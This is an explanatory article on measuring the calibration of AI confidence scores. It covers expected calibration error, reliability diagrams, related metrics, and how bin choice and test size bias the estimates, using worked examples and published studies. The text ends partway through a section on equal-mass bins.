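# Calibration metrics for AI confidence: expected calibration error, confidence-accuracy correlation and their limits as safety thresholds

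## Confidence scores and what it means for them to be calibrated

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that a system attaches to an answer, and users read it as the chance that the answer is correct. Calibration is the match between these scores and how often the answers are correct. Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' billing questions. Answers scored 0.9 or higher go straight to the customer, and staff review the rest. The company is counting on answers scored 0.9 to be right about nine times in ten. If they are right only seven times in ten, customers get three times as many wrong answers from that group as the company planned for.

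Arrangements like this predate today's language models. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics trained a program to assign codes to written descriptions of workplace injuries, and accepted the program's code only when its confidence exceeded a preset threshold. In survey year 2014, the program assigned 26 percent of the occupation codes. According to Bureau slides, the program could be trusted because its predicted probability was roughly the true probability, which is a claim about calibration that needs to be checked against outcomes.

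Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that standard calibration metrics take only two inputs for each answer, a confidence score and a judgement of whether the answer was correct. The formulas stay the same from task to task, and most of the difficulty is in getting the two inputs.

### Where the confidence score comes from

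A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability the model assigned to that exact string. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68. The product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.88. Both numbers measure how likely the wording was, not how likely the answer is to be correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which mean the same thing but split the probability between them. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

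Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only that text, across five open models and four question-answering datasets. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Accuracy was the same in both cases because the answers were the same. A reported token score therefore means little without the prompt used to compute it.

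A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. Kim and Kang prompt the model for its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess is correct. This works with any model that returns text and takes almost no extra computation. However, the stated scores tend to be high and round, and they are unstable. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found that slightly different prompt templates produced scores that barely correlated with one another. They tested five Qwen2.5 models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

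A model's stated percentage is more than its token probability put into words, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026). Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues intervened on models' internal activations and found that the models formed a representation of confidence just after finishing the answer, then retrieved it when prompted for a number. That representation accounted for a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities left unexplained. Models also convey confidence through hedges such as "probably", and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) maps such phrases to numerical distributions so that they can be compared with the other signals.

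Another method combines prompting with token probabilities. The operator shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score, known as P(True).

A confidence score can also come from agreement among repeated samples. The operator asks the same question 20 times with some randomness in the sampling, and if 17 of the answers match, the score is 0.85. This takes 20 runs instead of one. With free text, the operator also needs a way to decide which answers match, and a common approach uses a second model to test whether each of two answers implies the other. Agreement can be misleading, because a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it all 20 times.

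Finally, developers can train a separate predictor of correctness. They take answers marked right or wrong and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe takes little compute to run but requires access to the model's internals, which the operator of a closed commercial model usually lacks. It can also learn something other than what its designers intended. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In most of their factual-recall tests, a classifier given only the words of the question did just as well, so the probes may have been detecting which kinds of question are hard.

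Each method has many variants. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, covers 27 of them, of which 10 are based on token probabilities, 13 on agreement and 4 on the model's own statements. The methods are not interchangeable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated percentages are not, or the reverse. Kim and Kang found that in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the text before the answer reversed which of the two had the lower calibration error. A calibration result applies to a model combined with a particular way of extracting its confidence, so the billing company in the example would need a result for the method it uses.

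### Judging whether an answer is correct

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade because the letter either matches the key or does not. Programming tasks have unit tests, and many mathematics problems have a final answer that a grader can verify. Short written answers need a rule for what counts as a match. Under exact match, "Paris, France" is wrong if the key says "Paris". Kim and Kang's default rule is more lenient and accepts an answer if, after normalisation, it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. That rule accepts "Paris, France", but it would also accept "anywhere except Paris". The choice of rule affects calibration as well as accuracy, because if a stricter rule marks more answers wrong and the confidence scores do not change, the model looks more overconfident.

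Calibration is much harder to measure for open-ended answers, such as summaries or medical advice, because they can be good in many different ways and can be partly right. Usually, a person or another model labels each response as correct or incorrect, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that this loses important detail. They consider how to define both confidence and correctness for such text an open research problem.

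Competent judges may also disagree. A 2025 tutorial in ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, describes how annotators' votes are commonly merged into one label, and how the split can be kept instead. If votes are merged by majority, a set of answers that three out of five doctors would accept are all marked correct. A model that gave each answer a confidence of 0.6 would then look badly underconfident, even though 0.6 is the share of doctors who agree.

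The confidence score and the correctness judgement must also refer to the same answer, which Kim and Kang call the alignment rule. A researcher breaks this rule by reading the token probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer. When Kim and Kang did this deliberately, keeping the same prompt, the average token score fell by 0.458.

### The definition and where it came from

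Write $c$ for the confidence score, and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The scores are calibrated if

$$E[Y \mid c] = c.$$

Because $Y$ is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the chance that it equals 1. The equation therefore means that $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$ for every score $p$ the system uses. For example, 70 percent of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. Machine-learning researchers sometimes call this confidence calibration to distinguish it from stricter definitions, which also apply to the probabilities a model gives to the options it did not choose.

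Calibration is defined over a whole population of answers, so results in a small sample can differ from the scores by chance. If a perfectly calibrated system gives ten independent answers a score of 0.7, there is about a one in twenty chance that four or fewer are right. Even when scores are calibrated, they don't show which of the answers scored 0.7 are wrong, or why a score is low. Answers to an ambiguous question and to a question about a fact the model never learned can both get 0.5, but asking the user to clarify would help only with the ambiguous question.

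The idea comes from weather forecasting. The US National Weather Service began a nationwide programme of rain probability forecasts in 1965. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, this produced a unique collection of very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers had evaluated in detail. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported on American programmes of this kind and concluded that forecasters could produce reliable probabilities. Meteorologists use "reliable" to mean calibrated.

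Later writers usually quote the definition of calibration in the statistician A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), under which 30 percent of the events that a forecaster gives a 30 percent probability should occur in the long run. Dawid liked that nobody has to know, or even believe in, a "true" probability of rain on a particular day. Nor does anyone need a "true" probability that a language model's answer to a factual question is right, because calibration requires only a record of scores and outcomes, and each answer is either right or wrong.

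Dawid studied a forecaster who makes one forecast after another, sees each outcome, and always obeys the laws of probability. He proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. So a language model's internal consistency is no evidence that it is calibrated, and someone has to compare its confidence scores with the outcomes to find out.

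### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots that comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration is the diagonal. If a system used only a few different scores, an analyst could plot one point for each. Most systems produce scores that rarely repeat exactly, so the usual method is to group similar scores into bins. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) calls this method "binning and counting".

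Suppose a bin holds 200 answers with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, averaging 0.86, and 142 of them are correct. The share correct is 0.71, so the analyst plots a point at (0.86, 0.71). The point lies below the diagonal, which means the system is overconfident in that range. A point above the diagonal would mean underconfidence. Expected calibration error, the most widely used calibration metric, averages the size of the gap between average score and share correct over all bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

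Analysts often put a histogram of the scores under the diagram. The histogram is worth checking first because it shows how many forecasts are behind each point. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the example of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over one summer. There were 92 forecasts for ten bins, or about nine per bin on average, and in a bin of nine a single rainy day moves the point by 11 percentage points.

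### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

A system can be calibrated and still be useless for deciding when to act. Dawid noted that a forecaster who always quoted the long-run frequency of rain would be perfectly calibrated. The missing quality is discrimination, meaning how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. (AUROC, the usual measure of it, is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half.)

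Three hypothetical systems give the same answers to the same 100 questions, and 70 of those answers are right. The systems differ only in their confidence scores. System A gives every answer a score of 0.7. Systems B and C both divide the answers into a group of 60, of which 54 are right, and a group of 40, of which 16 are right. B gives each answer in the first group a score of 0.9 and each answer in the second 0.4, while C gives them 0.99 and 0.92.

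| System | Calibrated | Discriminates | Answers at or above 0.9 | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 0 | none |
| B | yes | yes | 60 | 6 |
| C | no | yes, as well as B | 100 | 30 |

With a cut-off of 0.9, A never acts alone. B acts alone on 60 answers and is wrong on a tenth of them, as its scores imply. C ranks the answers exactly as B does, but its inflated scores put all 100 above the cut-off, so it acts on all of them, including the 30 that are wrong.

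Recalibration can repair a fault like C's. It adjusts scores after training so that they better match observed accuracy. In Dawid's example, if it rains on only 20 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, the user reads a 30 percent forecast as 20 percent. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before they become probabilities. The developer chooses that number using held-out data, to lower confidence if it was too high or raise it if it was too low.

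A has a different fault. It gives every answer the same score, so no adjustment of that score will reveal which 30 answers are wrong. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution, or how well forecasts separate cases that turn out differently.

### Two meanings of "safety threshold"

The phrase "safety threshold" has two meanings. One is a confidence threshold, the minimum score at which a system acts on its answer instead of abstaining or referring the case to a person. Examples are the billing company's 0.9 and the cut-off that the Bureau of Labor Statistics used for injury codes. The software applies the threshold to each answer separately, and the immediate effect is to divide the cases between the software and staff.

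The other is a pass mark, a limit on a metric that a system must meet before release, such as an expected calibration error below 0.05. An evaluator applies it to the whole system, using a set of test questions, to reach a single decision on release. The 0.05 is an average gap between confidence and accuracy, while the 0.9 is a level of confidence in one answer, so the two cannot be compared directly. System A has a calibration error of zero on those 100 questions, so it would meet any such pass mark. But with a confidence threshold of 0.9 it would refer every question to staff, and with a threshold of 0.6 it would act on all 100 and get 30 wrong.

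Anyone who wants to apply a calibration threshold will probably have to measure calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports and model cards for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The documents for all nine families included results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration figure. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included one.

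## How expected calibration error is computed

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average size of the gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy at that confidence. As before, $c$ is the confidence score, and $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over a whole population of answers,

$$\text{true ECE} = E\,\bigl|\,E[Y \mid c] - c\,\bigr|.$$

The inner term, $E[Y \mid c]$, is the accuracy among answers with score $c$. Subtracting $c$ gives the gap at that score. The outer expectation averages the sizes of these gaps over all answers, so scores that the system uses often count for more. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) interprets the result as the average amount by which a model's probabilities are wrong.

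ECE is simple to compute for System C in the previous section because it used only two scores. It gave 60 answers a score of 0.99 and got 90 percent of them right, a gap of 0.09. It gave the other 40 a score of 0.92 and got 40 percent right, a gap of 0.52. If we treat those 100 answers as the whole population, ECE is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 0.26.

When scores rarely repeat, there are too few answers at each score to measure its accuracy. Comparing each score with its own outcome doesn't measure calibration either. System A, which gave all 100 answers a score of 0.7 and got 70 right, was perfectly calibrated, but each right answer is 0.3 away from its score and each wrong answer is 0.7 away, which averages to 0.42. Bins group many answers together so that their outcomes can be averaged before calculating the gap between score and accuracy.

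### The binned estimate

The analyst sorts the answers into bins, as for a reliability diagram, and takes the mean confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(b)$, and the share correct, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$, in each bin $b$. The next step is to take the absolute difference between the two and multiply it by the bin's share of all the answers, $n_b/N$. Adding up the results gives

$$\text{binned ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

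In this formula, a bin's confidence is the mean of its scores, which may differ from the bin's midpoint. If the scores between 0.9 and 1.0 average 0.98, using the midpoint of 0.95 would understate the system's confidence by 0.03.

Researchers use "ECE" for both the population quantity and the binned estimate. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that several authors prefer "empirical" or "estimated" to "expected" because the binned estimate is not a true expectation. The binned estimate also depends on the choice of bins, which the next section covers.

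The usual citation for the formula is Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, although the same three researchers had already used it in a 2014 preprint, *Binary Classifier Calibration*. They were testing ways to recalibrate classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions. They sorted the predictions into ten bins and, for each bin, compared the mean predicted probability of "yes" with the share of cases where the answer was yes. A predicted probability near 0 was therefore a confident "no", whereas a confidence score near 0 means the system expects its own answer to be wrong.

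*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) says the 2015 paper left it unclear how to place the bins and how to handle more than two possible answers. The version that spread through deep learning comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). It uses bins of equal width and considers only the model's top answer, comparing that answer's probability with whether it was correct.

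Guo and colleagues used ECE to show that newer image classifiers could be more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, an old five-layer network misclassified 44.9 percent of the test images and had an ECE of 4.85 percent. A 110-layer network misclassified only 27.8 percent, but its ECE was 16.53 percent. Temperature scaling reduced that ECE to 1.26 percent without changing any of the network's answers. Lane counts 82 calibration metrics and estimates that researchers have proposed about ten a year since Guo's paper. ECE is still the most common one in deep learning, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

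### A worked example

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and an analyst sorts the answers into five bins.

| Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Share of answers × size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.010 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.020 |
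| **1,000** | **0.82** | **0.795** | **+0.025** | **0.045** |

Binned ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.045. In the top bin, the confidence scores imply 380 correct answers and the system got 360, a difference of 20. In the bottom bin, they imply 55 and the system got 65, a difference of 10. The differences across all five bins add up to 45 answers in 1,000, or 0.045.

The same table gives three other summaries of the system's calibration:

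- net overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.025;
- the largest gap in any bin is 0.10;
- the root-mean-square gap is about 0.052.

### Net overconfidence and the direction of the error

Net overconfidence is smaller than ECE here because the system is underconfident in the bottom bin and overconfident in three others. The overconfident bins contribute 0.035 to ECE and the underconfident bin contributes 0.010. ECE adds these two amounts, while net overconfidence subtracts the second from the first. Berta and colleagues prove that true ECE also splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, and show how to estimate each.

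The size of net overconfidence cannot exceed ECE when both are computed from the same bins. If the two are equal, all the gaps between confidence and accuracy run in the same direction. If net overconfidence is smaller, Lane explains, the system is overconfident in some parts of the scale and underconfident in others. The sign of the figure depends on the convention used. Lane subtracts confidence from accuracy, so a negative number means overconfidence. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, mistakenly describes points above the diagonal of a reliability diagram as overconfident, when they are underconfident.

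ECE alone does not show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. If every gap in the worked example were reversed, the ECE would still be 0.045, but the top bin's accuracy would be 1.00 instead of 0.90, and the system would make no errors there instead of 40. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an extreme case, a model that answers every question correctly but states 0 percent confidence each time, so its calibration error is 100 percent.

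For this reason, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report overconfidence alongside ECE. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of their tests, a model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It also states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probability from US life tables. Four of the models show how differently the errors can be distributed:

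| Model | ECE | Mean confidence | Mean accuracy | Net overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 0.029 | 54.1% | 54.2% | −0.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.063 | 49.8% | 54.0% | −4.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.085 | 59.8% | 54.5% | +5.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.185 | 72.0% | 53.5% | +18.5 points |

GPT-o3 was sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident, and these errors almost cancelled out, while Llama's error was nearly all overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had fairly similar ECEs, but Claude was underconfident on average and GPT-4o was overconfident.

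The gap between confidence and accuracy depended largely on how hard the question was. Averaged over the models, confidence on the hardest questions, where the guess had to be within one year, was 34.2 percent and the correct probability was 9.6 percent. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5 percent and the correct probability was 92.0 percent. The overconfidence on hard questions and the underconfidence on easy ones would partly cancel out in the mean confidence over the whole test.

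### Maximum and root-mean-square error

Lane presents ECE, the root-mean-square error and the largest gap as members of one family:

$$\left(\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|^{p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

This formula gives binned ECE when $p = 1$ and the root-mean-square calibration error when $p = 2$. As $p$ grows, the largest gap increasingly dominates the result, and in the limit the formula gives the maximum calibration error (MCE). For the same answers and bins, ECE is never larger than the root-mean-square error, which is never larger than MCE. In the worked example, the three values are 0.045, 0.052 and 0.10.

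Root-mean-square and maximum calibration error differ more from ECE when the gaps between confidence and accuracy are more uneven. Suppose one system is off by 0.05 at every score, while another is perfectly calibrated on nine tenths of its answers and off by 0.50 on the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.05. The root-mean-square and maximum errors are also 0.05 for the first system, but 0.16 and 0.50 for the second. An evaluator who wants to catch concentrated errors would therefore learn more from either of these measures than from ECE.

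Root-mean-square calibration error is common in current benchmarks, sometimes under a less specific name. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult questions, reports it in a column headed "Calibration Error", based on the models' stated confidence. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) uses the same measure. It asks models to prove 398 results in theoretical computer science and compares their stated confidence with whether a verifier accepts each proof. Comparing these figures with another model's ECE would be unfair to the benchmarked model, because a model's root-mean-square error is always at least as large as its ECE.

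Leaving out the square root causes the opposite problem. The mean squared gap in the worked example is 0.00275, which would look like near-perfect calibration to someone who mistook it for an average gap. A University of Washington course note, *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, defines this squared version and abbreviates it SCE. Nixon and colleagues use SCE for static calibration error, which covers every class, so the abbreviation alone is not enough to identify the metric.

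Maximum calibration error also appeared in the papers by Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, where a developer may want to limit the largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any level of confidence. But in the worked example, the largest gap is in the bottom bin, where the system's accuracy is higher than its confidence. Maximum calibration error has no sign, so a reader who saw only "0.10" could mistake it for dangerous overconfidence.

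The maximum error also ignores how many answers are in the bin. Guo and colleagues tested a network that reads house numbers in photographs and found an ECE of 0.44 percent and a maximum error of 19.36 percent. A bin's gap times its share of the images cannot exceed ECE, so the worst bin held at most about 2.3 percent of the images.

Recalibration can also lower ECE while raising the maximum error. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten categories, a method called Bayesian binning reduced ECE from 4.6 percent to 0.54 percent, the lowest of the six methods tested. But it raised the maximum error from 33.78 percent to 72.64 percent, the highest of the six. The bin with that error can have held at most about 75 of the 10,000 test images. Guo and colleagues warn that the maximum seems very sensitive to the binning scheme and is less suited to small test sets. A large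 maximum is probably best treated as a reason to look at the reliability diagram and count the answers in that bin.

The bin with the largest gap between confidence and accuracy may not be the one that matters most to an operator. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a gap of 0.05 among its most confident answers on a gap-filling task, but its maximum error was 0.22, in a lower-confidence bin.

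The University of Washington note handles rare scores by multiplying each gap by its bin's share of the answers before taking the maximum. In the worked example, this gives 0.020, from the top bin, instead of 0.10, from the bottom bin. The weighted maximum can never exceed ECE, while the more common unweighted maximum is always at least as large as ECE.

### Top-answer and class-by-class error

Standard ECE evaluates only the model's confidence in the answer it chose. Many classifiers also give a probability to every other option, and those probabilities can be miscalibrated even when confidence in the top answer is calibrated on average.

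Suppose a classifier screens 100 patients for a disease. It gives 50 of them a 0.9 probability of having it, and 40 do. It gives the other 50 a 0.1 probability, and none has it. If ECE is computed from the classifier's top answer for each patient, these count as 50 predictions of "disease" and 50 of "no disease", all with a confidence of 0.9. Since 90 of the 100 predictions are correct, the ECE is zero. But only 80 percent of the patients given a 90 percent probability of disease have it.

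Class-wise ECE reveals the problem. The analyst takes the probabilities for one class at a time, bins them, and compares each bin's mean probability with the share of cases that belong to the class. This gives a separate ECE for each class $k$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_k = \sum_{b} \frac{n_{b,k}}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{share}(b,k) - \mathrm{prob}(b,k)\bigr|.$$

Here $n_{b,k}$ is the number of cases whose probability for class $k$ falls in bin $b$, $\mathrm{prob}(b,k)$ is the mean of those probabilities, and $\mathrm{share}(b,k)$ is the share of those cases that belong to class $k$. Class-wise ECE is the average of $\mathrm{ECE}_k$ over all classes. It is 0.10 for the screening example.

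With many classes, the class-wise figure can be misleadingly small. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes overstates the probability of its top answer by 0.10 every time and understates the other 999 by 0.10 in total. The errors for each case add up to 0.20, so averaging over the 1,000 classes gives a class-wise error of at most 0.0002. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out very small probabilities, for example those below 0.01, so that they do not dominate the average.

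The choice can reverse a comparison between recalibration methods. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin on held-out data. They compared the ordinary form with one that does this separately for each class, and scored both with ECE and with a version of ECE that differs only in treating each class separately. These are the results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

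| Metric | No recalibration | Ordinary binning | Class-by-class binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| Class-conditional ECE | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Class-by-class binning was worse than doing nothing when measured by ECE, but the best of the three when measured by the class-conditional metric. Nixon and colleagues point out that a method will look too good on a metric that matches its assumptions, and each form of binning did best on the metric that grouped the scores in the same way.

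If a language model writes free text and gives one confidence score, only the top-answer version can be computed. In multiple-choice tests, a model can give a probability for every option, as Michael and colleagues asked theirs to do. But the letters mean different things in different questions, so a class-wise error for "B" would mostly indicate a bias towards that position. Class-wise error is more useful when the labels have a fixed meaning, as diagnoses and injury codes do.

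### Where the errors lie and what they cost

ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same way wherever it occurs. In the worked example, the second bin's scores imply an error rate of 35 percent, and the actual rate is 40 percent. The top bin's scores imply an error rate of 5 percent, but the actual rate is 10 percent, twice as high. The ratio can be even larger when scores are closer to 1. If answers with a score of 0.999 are 99 percent accurate, the gap is only 0.009, but the system makes ten times as many errors as its scores imply.

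Very different gaps across the bins can also produce the same ECE. If the four lower bins in the example were perfectly calibrated and the top bin had an accuracy of 0.8375, ECE would still be 0.045, but 65 of the 400 most confident answers would be wrong instead of 40. This difference matters to an operator who lets the system act only on its most confident answers, as a later section on confidence thresholds explains.

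The formula also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. For the billing company, telling a customer the wrong office hours and the wrong amount owed each count as one wrong answer. The consequences also depend on the direction of the miscalibration. Underconfidence sends staff some answers they didn't need to check, while overconfidence sends customers more wrong answers than the company planned for. The method of Berta and colleagues can also estimate weighted calibration errors, but someone still has to choose the weights, because they can't be derived from the confidence scores and outcomes.

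## How the choice of bins and the size of the test change the result

Binned ECE depends partly on where the analyst draws the bins and how many answers are in the test, neither of which is a property of the system. Wide bins can hide real gaps between confidence and accuracy, which lowers ECE, while bins with few answers show gaps that are due only to chance, which raises it. Which error is larger can't be determined from a single ECE figure.

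### Gaps that cancel inside a wide bin

Suppose a system gives 500 answers a score of 0.61 and gets 71 percent of them right. It gives another 500 a score of 0.69 and gets 59 percent right. It is underconfident by 0.10 on the first group and overconfident by 0.10 on the second. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 answers fall into the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so binned ECE is 0. With twenty bins, a boundary at 0.65 separates the two groups, and binned ECE is 0.10, which is the correct figure.

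Nixon and colleagues wrote a short program that produces a more extreme case, with 450 wrong answers that each have a score of 0.52 and 550 right answers that each have a score of 0.58. The ECE is 0.003 with a single bin and about 0.47 with a separate bin for each score.

Splitting a bin can raise binned ECE but never lower it. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's net error, so overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel, and splitting the bin can separate them. Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins splits every bin in half, so ECE for the same answers is always at least as large with 20 bins. Going from 10 to 15 moves some of the boundaries, so ECE can rise or fall.

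Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binned error never exceeds true error, whatever the bins. For any set of bins, they showed how to construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. Real systems are unlikely to be that extreme, so they also tested an image classifier whose scores they had recalibrated by fitting a smooth curve. On 25,000 ImageNet photographs, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but using finer bins, they concluded that the true error was at least twice as high. These figures are root-mean-square errors, but they found the same pattern with ECE.

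One solution is to bin the scores that the system itself reports. If a system can output only ten different scores, each score can have its own bin, so overconfidence at one score can't cancel out underconfidence at another. The method fits a smooth curve to the scores, then replaces each score with the average of the curve's values in its bin. Answers in the same bin then all get the same score, but an evaluator can measure the system's calibration error.

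### Gaps that come from noise

Narrow bins have fewer answers in them, so chance has more effect on the share correct. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. In a bin of $n$ independent answers with true accuracy $p$, the share correct has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A normally distributed quantity is on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations away from its mean. The expected gap in a perfectly calibrated bin is therefore about

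$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

At a true accuracy of 0.5, the expected gap is about 0.09 for a bin of 20 answers and 0.009 for a bin of 2,000. At an accuracy of 0.9, it is about 0.05 for a bin of 20. The approximation is poor when a bin has only a few answers or when accuracy is very close to 1.

For a whole test, the effect grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The next table applies the formula to a perfectly calibrated system with equal numbers of answers and an accuracy of about 0.8 in every bin. The system's true ECE is zero, so the ECE values in the table are due entirely to noise.

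| Answers in the test | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

With 200 answers and ten bins, this faultless system would usually fail a pass mark of 0.05.

The noise doesn't average out across bins because ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap before averaging. If a bin's true gap is large, chance is about as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it, but if the true gap is zero, chance can only widen it. Better calibrated systems therefore have a larger upward bias in their binned ECE.

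Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. Nobody knows the true error of a real model, so they created artificial test data for which they could calculate it. They chose a distribution of confidence scores and a curve giving the accuracy at each score, which together determine the true error. To keep the simulations realistic, they fitted both to ten image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They drew 1,000 random test sets, computed the binned error of each, and compared the average with the true error. They used root-mean-square error, so their percentages are not directly comparable with ECE.

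The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and generally shrank as the true error grew. With 200 images and the usual 15 equal-width bins, a measured error of 12 percent could mean a true error of 5 or 8 percent, depending on how the scores were distributed. Even with 5,000 images, the measured error of a perfectly calibrated model could be 2 percent.

This bias also distorts measurements of how much recalibration helps, because the upward bias in ECE is larger when confidence is better calibrated. Suppose a system with an accuracy of 0.8 is overconfident by 0.10 in every bin and recalibration removes the error completely. With 200 answers in ten equally full bins, the expected ECE is about 0.11 before recalibration and 0.07 afterwards, so an improvement of 0.10 looks like 0.04. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner,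 2022) measured the benefit of recalibrating several image classifiers on test sets of different sizes. With the common calibration metrics, the apparent benefit depended on the size of the test set and could be much too large or much too small.

### How many answers a test needs

Roelofs and colleagues also simulated testing whether a model is miscalibrated at all, which an evaluator is likely to ask. They set the test to wrongly flag a perfectly calibrated model 5 percent of the time and counted how often it missed a real calibration error. Detecting an error of 2 percent took more than 10,000 samples. With fewer than 500 samples, the test could reliably detect only errors above 10 percent.

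The simulated scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 500 such scores are divided into 15 equally full bins, a rough calculation gives a perfectly calibrated model a root-mean-square error of about 7 percent from noise alone. With 10,000 samples, noise still contributes about 1.6 percent, which is close to the 2 percent error the test is meant to detect. There is less noise if most of a language model's scores are near 1 and most of its answers are right, so a smaller test might be enough. Even then, a few hundred questions are unlikely to confirm that the model's calibration error is below 2 percent.

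Analysts often calculate a margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test data and recomputing the metric for each. This shows how much ECE varies but doesn't remove its bias. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 22 models on text-labelling tasks with at most 500 items each. One model, Jev, is a commercial system that chooses from a list of labels and returns a confidence score. Its ECE for classifying figures of speech was 0.039, with a bootstrap interval of 0.036 to 0.074. The estimate is near the bottom of the interval because each new sample adds its own noise to that of the original test.

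### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

The bins so far have mostly been of equal width, such as ten bins that each cover 0.1 of the scale. Neural networks tend to give scores close to 1, so one or two of these bins may contain most of the answers. Equal-mass bins avoid this. The analyst sorts the answers by score and divides them into groups of the same size, so the bins are narrower where the scores are closer together.

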